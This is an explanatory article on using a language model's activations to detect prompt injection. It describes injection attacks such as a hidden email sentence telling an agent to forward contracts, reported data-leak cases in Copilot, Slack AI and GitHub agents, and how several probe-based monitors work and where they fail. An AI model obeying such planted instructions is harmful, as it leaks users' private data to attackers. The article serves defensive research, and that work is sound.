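# Using a language model's internal activations to detect prompt injection in deployed systems

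## What is prompt injection, and what can be read inside a model?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The attacker writes text that the model will read, and this text causes the model to do what the attacker wants instead of what its user asked for. The term dates from 2022. The attack is most dangerous for AI agents, language models with access to tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a file store, because they can act on what they read.

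Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's emails. One looks like an enquiry from a supplier but contains a sentence telling the agent to forward a file of contracts to an outside address. The user did not write that sentence and may never see it, because it can be hidden in white text on a white background, which a model can still read. Anthropic used a nearly identical example to explain the risk when it released Claude Opus 4.5.

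Developers train their models to ignore such sentences and also scan incoming text for them. Some scanners use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the text. How much developers can learn from those numbers depends on how the attack works and how the model processes an email.

### One stream of tokens

The agent's software joins everything the model receives into a single text: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier replies, and the tool output (here, the ten emails). It then splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts the next token from all those before it. Tags in the text mark the supposed speaker of each part. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the tags as also setting an order of authority, in which the developer's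 instructions outrank the user's, and the model may use tool output as information but must not follow instructions in it.

Nothing in the model's architecture enforces that order. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that a conventional model gives a token the same starting representation wherever it occurs, so the word "forward" begins as the same numbers in the user's request and in the attacker's email. The model has to infer from context which of the two to follow. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed commands into a web form and the database executed them. Programmers fixed it with queries that keep commands and data separate whatever the data contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the same fix can't be applied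 to language models and that there may never be a complete one.

Ye and colleagues measured how models internally represent the source of a piece of text, and found that the text's style affects this representation more than its tag does. Models represent a command that sounds like a user's much like an actual user command, even inside tags that mark it as tool output.

Zverev and colleagues tested the effect of the missing separation more directly by adding it to several models. They rotated the numbers that initially represent each data token, then trained the models as usual, with no attacks in the training data. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of indirect attacks, but only from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The lack of a built-in marker therefore looks like a large part of why these attacks succeed, but probably not the whole reason.

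Ordinary agents often ignore injected instructions. When Ye and colleagues planted a plain injection in a web page, it succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model but one, where it succeeded in 26%. Persistent attackers do better. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts at each scenario. The attacks succeeded 8% of the time, or 1.4% with extra safeguards on. The company called even a 1% rate a meaningful risk.

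### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions into the chat to get around a model's restrictions or extract its hidden instructions. Early work assumed attacks of this kind. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the model is likely to retrieve later. The email that asks for the contracts is an indirect injection. Its author needs only the user's email address, not access to the agent, and the user is the victim.

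Harmless text often contains instructions too. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, count a passage in tool output as an injection only when it directs the agent to do something other than what the user requested. A colleague's email asking everyone to bring a laptop to a meeting does not qualify, because it is addressed to its human readers. Such requests are common in email, so a detector that flags every imperative sentence would be useless there.

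Researchers have demonstrated indirect injection against several widely used products. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs a case in which a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send a company's internal data to an outsider without a click from anyone. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* showed that a message in a public channel could lead Slack's assistant to leak material from private channels. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a public post on the code-hosting site GitHub led an agent linked to the site through a connector to publish data from its user's private projects.

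Microsoft fixed its flaw before it became public and reported no sign of real attacks. Slack (2024) also issued a patch and found no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that security researchers at Cato AI Labs disclosed three more flaws in Copilot on 3 December 2026, which an unread email could exploit. Microsoft has patched those too. Real attackers are also trying the method. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants.

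### From tokens to activations

When the tenth email enters the model, each of its tokens becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) examines two models, one from the Qwen family that uses 2,048 numbers per token and one from the Gemma family that uses 2,816.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a correction to each token's vector and adds it, so a vector h leaves the layer as h + a + m. The term a comes from the layer's attention heads, and m comes from a small network that works on each token separately. Engineers call this running total the residual stream.

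Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to every earlier one, with the weights adding up to 1, then takes a weighted average of the information stored at those tokens. A model has many heads, and they attend to different things. When the agent is about to answer, one head might place most of its weight on "summarise" in the user's request while another places it on "forward" in the tenth email. Some detectors monitor these weights directly.

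After a few layers, the two occurrences of "forward" have different vectors, because each now also reflects its context, such as the topic, the tone and the apparent speaker. If the model represents the difference between a request from its user and a request from a stranger, that difference must be somewhere in these later vectors. "Activations" means all the intermediate numbers, including the residual stream, and detectors usually read only a small part of them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses the vector for every token at one layer near the middle of the model. Kale and Vishwanath use the vector at the last token before the agent's reply begins, where attention can draw on the whole conversation.

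### The linear probe

None of the 2,048 numbers comes with a label. To get an answer out of them, developers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations. The simplest kind is linear and computes

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list with one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The dot means that the probe multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds the results.

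Suppose the vectors have only three numbers, with w = (1.5, −0.5, 2) and b = −3. If the email with the injection produces h = (2, −1, 0.5), its score is 3 + 0.5 + 1 − 3 = 1.5. An ordinary email that produces h = (0.5, 1, 1) scores 0.75 − 0.5 + 2 − 3 = −0.75. Many probes then convert the score to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score), which turns a score of zero into 0.5 and these two scores into about 0.82 and 0.32.

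To set the weights, developers run the model on texts they have labelled as attacks or as harmless, record h for each one, and let an optimisation procedure adjust w and b until the attacks score high and the harmless texts score low. This does not change the model itself. The weights reflect whatever best separates the two sets of examples, and Kale and Vishwanath warn that this may not be the injection.

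### Threshold, detection rate, false-positive rate and AUROC

The monitor flags any email that scores above a threshold, which someone has to choose. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. The counts below are invented. They show how many emails would be flagged using one probe at three thresholds, on a scale from 0 to 1, out of 100 emails with an injection and 1,000 without.

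| Threshold | Attacks flagged (of 100) | Harmless emails flagged (of 1,000) | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97 | 80 | 97% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 20 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 60 | 1 | 60% | 0.1% |

A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. The share of alarms that are real depends on both rates and on how common attacks are.

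To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two attacks score 1.5 and 0.2, and three harmless emails score −0.75, −0.1 and 0.6, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible attack-email pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

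The AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it doesn't show whether the threshold is well placed. With the threshold at zero, the probe in this example flags both attacks and one of the three harmless emails. If the same probe were used on another company's mailbox and every score were higher by 1, the AUROC would stay the same, but the probe would flag all three harmless emails.

### Who can read activations, and at what cost

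Activations stay in the memory of the machines that run the model, so a business that rents a model from a provider sees only the text it sends and receives. Companies that serve their own models can monitor activations, and so can anyone who downloads a model with public weights and runs it. Everyone else has to rely on the provider or work from the text. A probe is also specific to the model it was trained on. A probe with 2,048 weights cannot be applied to a vector of 2,816 numbers, and even when the lengths match, the same position in the vector will generally mean something different in another model.

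For those who do have access, reading activations takes little extra computation, because the model already computes them to produce its answer. On a vector of 2,048 numbers, a linear probe adds 2,048 multiplications and about as many additions, while a model with several billion parameters performs billions of operations for every token. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read the same text, which takes on the order of a second per item, according to Kale and Vishwanath. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that their best probes roughly matched such language-model monitors at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Their probes looked for requests for help with cyberattacks, so the accuracy may not carry over to injections, but the saving should, because it comes from reusing activations the model has already computed.

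Training a probe can take much more computing resources than running one because developers have to move large numbers of activations in and out of memory. At two bytes per number, the activations from a single layer for a 100,000-token conversation take up about 400 megabytes. Kramár and colleagues found that including long inputs in the training data increased the resources needed for training more than tenfold.

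## How do detectors turn activations into an alarm?

The main published activation monitors differ in which numbers they take from the model and which labels their developers trained them on. TaskTracker and Attention Tracker appeared in 2024, InstructDetector and PIShield in 2025, and BASIS in August 2026. All five work from the last token of the input.

### Comparing activations before and after the data

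TaskTracker compares the model's activations before and after it reads external data. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues at Microsoft and the German research centre CISPA presented the method in *Are you still on track!?* (2024). They considered it too hard to define what counts as an instruction, so they measured how far a text moves the model away from the user's task. They call any such movement task drift, even if the injected instruction is harmless.

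The detector runs the model twice, first on the user's request alone and then on the request followed by the external data. A fixed template around each input asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out and ends with the words "All requests that I am going to execute now are:". The model never writes the list. The detector records the activations at the template's last token in each run and subtracts the first set from the second. The template may not be necessary, since single-layer probes on one model, Mistral 7B, did equally well without it.

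Suppose again that the vectors have only three numbers and that the user has asked for a summary of the morning's emails. The activations are invented, the probe uses weights w = (2, −1, 1.5), b = −2 and a threshold of 0.5, and d is the difference between the two runs.

| Step | Ordinary email | Email with an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Activations after the request alone | (1.0, 0.5, −0.5) | (1.0, 0.5, −0.5) |
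| Activations after the request and the email | (1.2, 0.4, −0.3) | (1.9, −0.3, 0.7) |
| Difference d | (0.2, −0.1, 0.2) | (0.9, −0.8, 1.2) |
| Score w·d + b | −1.2 | 2.4 |
| Score after the logistic function | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Alarm | No | Yes |

For the email with the injection, the score is 2 × 0.9 + (−1) × (−0.8) + 1.5 × 1.2 − 2 = 2.4. The logistic function turns this into 0.92, which is above the threshold. The ordinary email changes the activations much less, and its score stays below the threshold.

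Subtracting the starting activations removes much of what depends on the user's request. If the user had asked for a translation, the activations might start at (2.5, −0.6, 0.3) and reach (2.6, −0.7, 0.5) after an ordinary email. The difference is (0.1, −0.1, 0.2), which scores −1.4 and raises no alarm. Without the subtraction, the same weights would score this harmless email at 4.65, higher than the attack in the table at 3.15. A probe trained on the final activations alone would learn different weights, but it would still have to work for every task a user might request.

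Abdelnabi and colleagues also built a version that raises an alarm when the two activations are far apart. In the example, the distance is 0.3 for the ordinary email and 1.7 for the one with the injection. The real detector first passes the activations through a small neural network trained to place clean inputs close to the user's request and attacks far from it. On Llama-3 8B, the average distance was 0.20 for clean inputs and 1.30 for attacks. The average for attacks fell to 0.67 when the injection opened with a plain "please answer the following" instead of a more insistent sentence. A threshold of 1 would catch most of the insistent attacks but miss most of the plain ones.

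The training set contained 418,110 clean examples and the same number of poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were paragraphs from a question-answering dataset with unrelated tasks, such as trivia questions, inserted at the beginning, middle or end. The researchers reserved malicious instructions and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, for testing. On that test, the linear probes reached an AUROC above 0.99 on all six models when they read a suitable layer. On Llama-3 8B the AUROC was 0.738 at the first layer tested, 0.994 at layer 23 and 0.972 at the last layer.

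Another test checked whether the probe simply reacts to any question. The attacks put a question directly to the model, while the clean texts contained the same question within the prose, after words such as "you may be wondering". On the small model Phi-3 3.8B, the AUROC was 0.577 at layer 7, little better than guessing, but 0.997 at layer 23. The deeper layers evidently separate a question addressed to the model from one that is just part of a text. Abdelnabi and colleagues could not tell what the activations capture, but they thought the probe might depend more on the structure of the input, such as where instructions appear, than on what the tasks mean.

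### Looking for instructions in the data alone

PIShield and InstructDetector process only the external data, not the user's request. Both treat any trace of an instruction in that data as suspicious, on the assumption that ordinary data contains none.

*PIShield* is the simpler of the two detectors. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the text to a model as if it were a user's message, take the residual stream at the last token of one layer, and apply logistic regression to it. To choose the layer, they trained a classifier for every layer on 80% of their examples and kept the layer whose classifier was most accurate on the remaining 20%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this was layer 14 of 32.

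PIShield used 20,000 examples. Half were clean texts, either short passages from a public collection of instructions and accompanying material or Wikipedia extracts of 100 to 10,000 words. The other half contained an instruction from the same collection, usually inserted into a clean text but sometimes on its own. With a threshold of 0.5, PIShield flagged an average of 0.5% of clean texts across six datasets and missed 1.4% of attacks across eight.

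InstructDetector, introduced in *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses gradients as well as activations. A gradient shows how a small change to each of a model's parameters would affect its output. InstructDetector pairs each document with the reply "Sure" and calculates how the parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. "Sure" is a more natural reply to an instruction than to a news article, so documents that contain instructions should produce different gradients from those that don't.

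Like PIShield, InstructDetector uses layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the last token's vector has 4,096 numbers. It also uses the gradients for the attention part of that layer, which are far more numerous. The detector compresses the gradients to 400,000 numbers and then to 4,096, joins them to the activations, and passes the result to a small neural network that decides whether the document contains an instruction. Wen and colleagues trained this network on only 200 texts, half of them with an inserted instruction. It correctly classified 99.60% of new texts of the same kind, and 96.90% of news articles with instructions from a different collection. Accuracy combines missed attacks and false alarms, so these figures don't give the detection rate or the false-positive rate.

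The gradients added less than one percentage point to these accuracies. With activations alone, accuracy was 99.30% on the familiar kind of text and 96.20% on the news articles. Computing gradients requires working backwards through the model from the reply to the parameters, which a model in normal use never does. That extra computation is hard to justify in a live product for so small a gain.

Both teams repeated their tests on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. Zou and colleagues found no layer at which PIShield worked well, and InstructDetector's accuracy on familiar texts fell from 99.60% to 73.95%. The signal therefore seems to arise largely from the training that makes a model follow instructions, which also makes injection possible.

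A detector that never sees the user's request cannot check whether an instruction conflicts with it. An email asking colleagues to bring a laptop to a meeting, for example, contains an instruction but is not an injection. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield may flag harmless texts of this kind. None of the 10,000 clean examples in its training data contained an instruction, so it could not have learned from them that such texts are harmless. PIShield's false-positive rate was 0.5% on encyclopaedia articles, stories and similar texts, but it could be much higher in an office mailbox.

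Because PIShield works from the data alone, businesses that rent a closed model and cannot see its activations can run PIShield on a small public model alongside the agent, as Zou and colleagues propose. The activations then show how the small model processes an email, which may differ from how the agent's model processes it.

### Following the model's attention

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) monitors attention weights instead of the residual stream. It reports that when a prompt contains an injection, certain heads shift their attention from the user's instruction to the attacker's, and calls this the distraction effect.

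Most heads do not show the effect reliably, so the first step is to find the few that do. Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and paired them with an instruction to say a certain word. They then made attacked copies by adding an order to ignore that instruction and say something else. For each head, they summed the attention that the last token places on the original instruction, and they kept the head only if

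(μ_N − kσ_N) − (μ_A + kσ_A) > 0

Here μ_N and σ_N are the mean and standard deviation of this attention for the normal sentences, and μ_A and σ_A are those for the attacked ones. The constant k, set to 4 in the paper, controls how clearly the two groups must be separated. Suppose a head places an average of 0.80 of its attention on the instruction normally and 0.30 under attack. With standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05, the result is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18, and the head is kept. If both standard deviations were 0.10, the result would be 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30, and the head would be dropped.

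Only about 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 passed this test. In use, the detector averages the attention that the selected heads place on the user's instruction, and it raises an alarm when this average, called the focus score, is low. On one dataset, the AUROC was 0.986 with the selected heads and 0.821 with all heads. Across five models and two datasets, the original AUROC scores ranged from 0.97 to 1.00.

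Hung and colleagues described their method as training-free, but Kawasaki and Lee (2026) point out in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* that it needs labelled examples of normal and attacked text to select the attention heads. They also found that the code Hung and colleagues published does not follow the formula in their paper. The code divides the attention on the instruction by the combined attention on the instruction and the data, which leaves out any attention on formatting tags.

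*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio. If a head places 0.30 of its attention on the instruction, 0.10 on the data and 0.60 on tags, the ratio is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. If an injection shifts the head's attention to 0.10 on the instruction and 0.30 on the data, the ratio falls to 0.25. BASIS computes this ratio for every head and passes all the ratios to two linear probes.

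The two probes take the same input but are trained on different labels. Qin and colleagues trained the presence probe on clean and attacked texts, labelled by whether they contained an injection. They trained the breach probe only on attacked texts, labelled by whether the model obeyed. Getting the breach labels required running the model on every attack and checking its reply, so a developer who changes the model or its standing instructions may need to collect these labels again. A penalty during training sets most of the probes' weights to zero. On Qwen3-8B, this typically left the presence probe with about 10 heads and the breach probe with 100 to 300.

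BASIS rejects an input only if both probes exceed their thresholds. It therefore passes an email whose injection the model is likely to ignore, and the user still gets a summary. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and 322 of the 500 attacks failed without any defence. The presence probe alone rejected all 500. The two probes together rejected about 40 of the 322 failed attacks and let through 8 of the 178 that succeeded.

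BASIS's presence probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models, but the attacks were easy to detect. Qin and colleagues built their standard attacks from 18 templates, placed each one after the ordinary text, and ended them all with the same demand for no further output. Attention Tracker also scored 1.000 on this data. Predicting which attacks would succeed was harder, and the breach probe, which was built for that task, averaged 0.953. The presence score reached only 0.707 on the same task, so a single score cannot both detect attacks and predict their success well.

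### Later tests of the early scores

The 2024 scores for TaskTracker and Attention Tracker are now mainly of historical interest. Abdelnabi and colleagues had already found that TaskTracker's AUROC dropped to 0.934 on a private Microsoft dataset with longer documents, more languages and subtler injections. It rose to 0.989 after they retrained the probe on similar data. Wen and colleagues later measured TaskTracker's accuracy at 89% to 96%. When Zou and colleagues tested it at a fixed threshold, it flagged 27.4% of clean texts and missed 31.7% of attacks. Attention Tracker flagged 32.8% and missed 55.3%.

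Wen, Zou and their colleagues were comparing older detectors with their own, so they had less reason to adjust the older ones carefully. Still, Zou and colleagues' results suggest that greater length can push a clean text's score past the threshold. Attention Tracker flagged almost no short clean texts but 98% to 99% of long ones, and TaskTracker flagged 71% to 86% of long ones.

Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as banking and injections appear in tool output. They reproduced its high score on short prompts, with an average AUROC of 0.97, but the average fell to 0.57 on AgentDojo. They had only 51 AgentDojo examples, so the exact figure is uncertain. On one model, attention to the user's instruction rose during an attack in about 42% of heads, instead of falling. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards all such heads.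 Kawasaki and Lee wrote a variant that weights every head by how well it separates attacks from clean inputs, whether its attention rises or falls. After training on AgentDojo examples, the variant averaged 0.94, compared with 0.62 for Attention Tracker.

PIShield has not performed equally well in every test either. On the attacks in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, an adapted version had an AUROC of 0.935 on a Gemma model but only 0.793 on a Qwen model.

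### Whether the alarm comes in time

The agent's model processes the whole input, including any new email, before it starts writing its reply. If the reply is a tool call, such as one that forwards a file, the software executes it. To prevent harm, the detector has to raise an alarm before the call is executed, and the software has to wait for the detector's result.

PIShield and InstructDetector need only the email, so they can screen it before the agent's model processes it. Wen and colleagues suggest removing suspicious documents from a collection in advance, when no user is waiting. Attention Tracker and BASIS can score the email only after the agent's model has processed it together with the user's request, but their scores are ready before the model writes its first token.

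TaskTracker's template is not part of the agent's normal input, so the detector needs two extra runs of the model, though the run with only the user's request is short. To save time, Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest running the detector while the model writes its reply. The alarm may then come partway through the reply.

Some detection methods use activations from the model's response. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* compares one such method with others and describes it as suitable only for monitoring or delayed intervention. Delayed intervention can still work for an agent if the software holds each tool call until the score is ready, so that an order to forward a file, for example, has no effect in the meantime. But if an assistant displays its answer as it writes, the user can see text before the score is ready.

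Running a detector usually adds only a short delay. Zou and colleagues measured an average of 0.033 seconds per text for PIShield, 0.038 for Attention Tracker and 0.519 for TaskTracker, although they ran Attention Tracker on a much smaller model. An agent that reads dozens of pages has to wait for a check each time new external data arrives, but not for follow-up questions about data it has already checked.

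Attention weights can take up a lot of memory. A standard way of extracting them stores one weight for every pair of tokens in every head, so doubling the length of the input quadruples the number of weights. In a test by Kawasaki and Lee with 2,048 tokens, extracting the weights raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, while a classifier that used the residual stream needed 2.2 gigabytes. Both Attention Tracker and BASIS use only the last token's weights, so software that extracts only those could avoid most of this memory use.

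| Detector | Access needed | Labels required | Alarm before the model acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | Residual stream; user's request separate from the data | Whether the data contains an injected task | Yes, if the software waits for the extra runs |
| Attention Tracker | Attention weights of the agent's model; position of the user's instruction | Normal or attacked, for a small set of generated sentences; more examples to set the threshold | Yes, before the first token of the reply |
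| PIShield | Residual stream of the agent's model or a separate one | Whether the text contains an instruction | Yes, even before the agent's model processes the data |
| InstructDetector | Residual stream and gradients of the agent's model or a separate one | Whether the text contains an instruction | Yes, even before the agent's model processes the data |
| BASIS | Attention weights of the agent's model; positions of the instruction and the data | Whether an injection is present; whether the model obeyed it | Yes, before the first token of the reply |

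## What did the polygraph debate establish, and how far does it carry over?

An activation monitor infers the presence or effect of a planted instruction, which nobody can observe directly, from activations that tend to change with it. Polygraph examiners infer lying from bodily changes in much the same way. Psychologists have studied the polygraph for about a century and roughly agree on how well it has performed in published studies, but not on whether those results apply to real cases.

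### How the tests work

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the electrical conductance of the skin while a person answers yes-or-no questions. The US National Research Council's review *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) notes that even practitioners claim only that these responses are stronger when a person lies, not that the instrument measures deception directly.

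People's bodies differ in how strongly they react, so one strong reaction means little by itself. Examiners therefore compare the same person's reactions to different questions, much as TaskTracker subtracts the activations after the user's request from those after the email. The oldest format compares relevant questions, such as "Did you rob the bank on Friday?", with neutral ones, such as "Is today Monday?". But an innocent suspect may also react more strongly to a question about the robbery.

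The comparison question test, now the most common format, replaces the neutral questions with uncomfortable ones, such as "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?" Examiners expect most people to lie, or at least to feel unsure of their answer. In some versions, they tell the person to lie. In theory, an innocent person worries more about the comparison questions and a guilty person more about the relevant ones. Suppose suspect A's skin conductance rises by 6 units on the relevant questions and 4 on the comparison questions, while suspect B's rises by 9 and 12. The examiner would judge A deceptive and B truthful, although B reacted more strongly to the questions about the crime.

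The examiner also influences the result. In an interview before the test, the examiner chooses the comparison questions and may try to convince the person that the instrument will detect any lie. This often includes a demonstration, which is sometimes deceptive. The National Research Council therefore treats a polygraph result as the product of both an interrogation and a measurement.

The concealed information test is designed to detect knowledge rather than lies, and *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* describes it as an assessment of memory. The examiner asks about a detail that only investigators and people with direct knowledge of the crime should know, and offers several possible answers. If the question is how a burglar got in, the answers might be the front entrance, the kitchen door, a bathroom window, the balcony or a room on the second floor. Someone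 who knows nothing about the burglary has a one in five chance of reacting most strongly to the true answer. The chance of doing so on each of five such questions is (1/5)^5, or about 1 in 3,000.

That calculation assumes that only knowledge of the crime makes the true answer stand out. The National Research Council gives the example of a suspect who owns an unregistered pistol and might react to questions about handguns without knowing anything about the murder weapon. The test also requires a known event with details that have stayed secret, so it cannot be used for general screening. *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* (Matsuda, Nittono and Allen, 2012) reports that police outside Japan have seldom used it.

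### Why no bodily response is specific to lying

A polygraph result shows a lie only if lying produces a distinctive mental state, that state produces a bodily change that the instrument records, and nothing else in the examination produces the same change. The last assumption is the weakest, because fear, anger, excitement and anxiety about the test can all affect the readings. An innocent weapons scientist might react more strongly to "Have you committed espionage?" than to a question about petty theft, and so might anyone who has been falsely accused before. The National Research Council points out that the theories practitioners use to explain the comparison question test also predict that truthful people will sometimes react like liars.

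An experiment with playing cards shows more directly that the body reacts to a card's significance, whether or not the answer about it is a lie. A person secretly picks a card, and the examiner asks about each card in turn. If the person denies having picked any of them, the reaction to the chosen card stands out, and that answer is the only lie. The same card still stands out if the person claims to have picked all of them, even though that answer is now the only true one.

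*Forensic "Lie Detection"* (Iacono, 2001) concluded that the comparison question test is biased against innocent people. The National Research Council raised a broader concern about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. If a polygraph separates students who committed a mock theft from students who did not, that shows only that it works for people like those students in situations like that one. Researchers cannot recruit real spies for a trial, so to expect the test to work on spies, they would need a well-supported theory of what causes the reactions a polygraph records. The council found that most polygraph research had not tried to develop one.

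### The 2003 review

The committee found 194 studies of polygraph accuracy and kept 57. The 57 had to meet criteria that included independent evidence of who was lying, both guilty and innocent examinees, and scorers who did not know the truth. These studies yielded 52 laboratory datasets with 3,099 examinations and seven field datasets with 582. Most laboratory examinees were students, military trainees or other volunteers, and the typical task was to lie about a mock crime. The field data came from the case files of police forces and polygraph examiners.

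The accuracy index used by the National Research Council's committee is the same measure as the AUROC. The committee reports a median of 0.86 for the laboratory datasets and 0.89 for the field datasets, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the laboratory data, the median was 0.88 for concealed information tests and 0.85 for comparison question tests, a difference the committee considered suggestive but far from conclusive. The share of correct verdicts also depends on the threshold and on how many examinees were lying, so a median of 0.86 does not mean that 86% of verdicts were correct.

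When about 10% of truthful examinees failed the polygraph, it caught between 43% and 100% of liars, depending on the study. Small samples explain some of this variation, since the median laboratory dataset had only 48 examinees, but the committee thought there were real differences too and had little success explaining them.

The National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents can tell lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", but only for people like those in the studies, who had no training in beating the test. It added that accuracy in real investigations was almost certainly lower than the 57 studies suggested. Laboratory examinees told one clear lie about a recent event and had little to lose, and the examiners and equipment were better than in ordinary use. Field studies examined real investigations but also tended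 to overstate accuracy, partly because they relied on cases that ended in a confession, which a failed polygraph test can itself bring about. The similarity between the laboratory and field medians is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

The National Research Council points to a precedent in medicine, where diagnostic tests seldom perform as well in general use as in their first evaluations, which usually involve clear-cut cases and expert technicians. Its committee was less sure about the effect of higher stakes. A guilty person with more to lose might react more strongly and be easier to catch, but an innocent person might also become more afraid and look guilty.

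All 57 studies concerned specific incidents, although the committee's main task was to assess the screening of employees. Screening questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information, are vaguer, and a truthful person may be unsure how to answer them. The committee expected accuracy to be lower in screening, and it calculated that nearly all the alarms would be false because so few employees are spies.

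### The defenders' case and the reply

The American Polygraph Association, the largest professional body of polygraph examiners, decided that from 2012 its members must use techniques with published evidence of accuracy, and it appointed a committee to identify them. Gougler, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, combined 38 studies covering 3,723 examinations. They put accuracy at 89.0% for comparison question tests about a single issue, 85.0% for those in which an examinee could lie on one question and tell the truth on another, and 86.9% overall. They called the polygraph highly accurate but said the data did not support claims of near-perfect accuracy.

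These percentages are shares of correct verdicts, averaged over liars and truthful people. They exclude the 12.8% of examinations that were inconclusive. With those included, the polygraph gave a correct verdict in about 76% of examinations (0.869 × 0.872). The analysis also excluded examinations in which researchers told people to use countermeasures.

Gougler and colleagues acknowledged that reliance on confessions, unpublished unfavourable results, and developers testing their own techniques may have inflated the accuracy figures. They left two techniques with reported accuracies of 99.4% out of their averages. The developers of both had taken part in the supporting studies. For one technique, the replication data that the committee first received contained only the cases that the scorers had judged correctly.

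Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, reviewed the research published since the 2003 report. They found that the quality of the research had changed little, and they agreed with the committee that the comparison question test does better than chance but has an unknown error rate. They also objected to defenders of the test citing the report as support for accuracy of 90% or more, because the committee had warned that the accuracy figures it reported from the studies were probably too high.

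The defenders replied with a larger analysis. In *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) gathered 138 datasets, 59 of them too recent for the 2003 review, and calculated an AUROC of 0.91. Handler had also served on the polygraph association's committee. To test the claim that laboratory results don't carry over to the field, Honts and his colleagues calculated the correlation between the truth and the verdict in both settings, and found it was 0.64 in experiments and 0.76 in field studies. They also found that accuracy rose with the examinees' motivation, which would suggest that experiments underestimate the polygraph's accuracy.

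That inference is weak. The most motivated examinees were those in the field studies, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of high stakes from that of selecting cases with confessions. When Honts and colleagues analysed the experiments alone, the correlation was 0.61 without an incentive and 0.66 with one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Both sides therefore accept that the published studies show fairly high accuracy. The critics have the stronger argument about real cases, because more studies with the same selection problem would not fix it. But they have shown only that nobody has measured accuracy in real cases well, not that it is low. Ginton proposed a new way to estimate it from real cases, and Iacono and Ben-Shakhar praised the idea but rejected the results. *A critical examination of Iacono and Ben‐Shakhar's critique of Ginton's innovative technique*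 (2020) argues that they misunderstood the data.

### What polygraphs and activation monitors have in common

Like a polygraph, an activation monitor relies on a correlation, and harmless text can produce the same pattern as an attack. An email about bringing a laptop to a meeting could set off a monitor, just as an innocent scientist can react to a question about espionage.

The harmless examples in a probe's training data matter as much as the comparison questions in a polygraph test. PIShield's clean training texts contained no instructions, so they resemble irrelevant polygraph questions such as "Is today Monday?". Abdelnabi and colleagues came closer to a comparison question when they tested TaskTracker on attacked and clean texts that contained the same question. A good set of harmless emails would likewise include many with requests, deadlines and orders meant for human readers.

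Both tests also have to find rare cases, but researchers mostly study them on data where those cases are common. In polygraph studies of specific incidents, often about half the examinees are guilty. Half of the examples in the training sets for TaskTracker, PIShield and InstructDetector were attacks, while a real mailbox might contain one attack among many thousands of emails. The polygraph was unsuitable for finding spies because they are so rare that most of the people it flagged would be innocent. Any detector with a similar error rate, whatever it measures, has the same problem when attacks are that rare.

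### Activations help produce the output

A polygraph measures responses such as sweating, but a person can lie without sweating, so the chart may not contain the information needed to identify a lie. A language model, by contrast, computes its reply from its activations, so an injected instruction can change what an agent does only by changing some of those activations. The information needed to detect a successful injection is therefore somewhere inside the model, even if a particular probe misses it.

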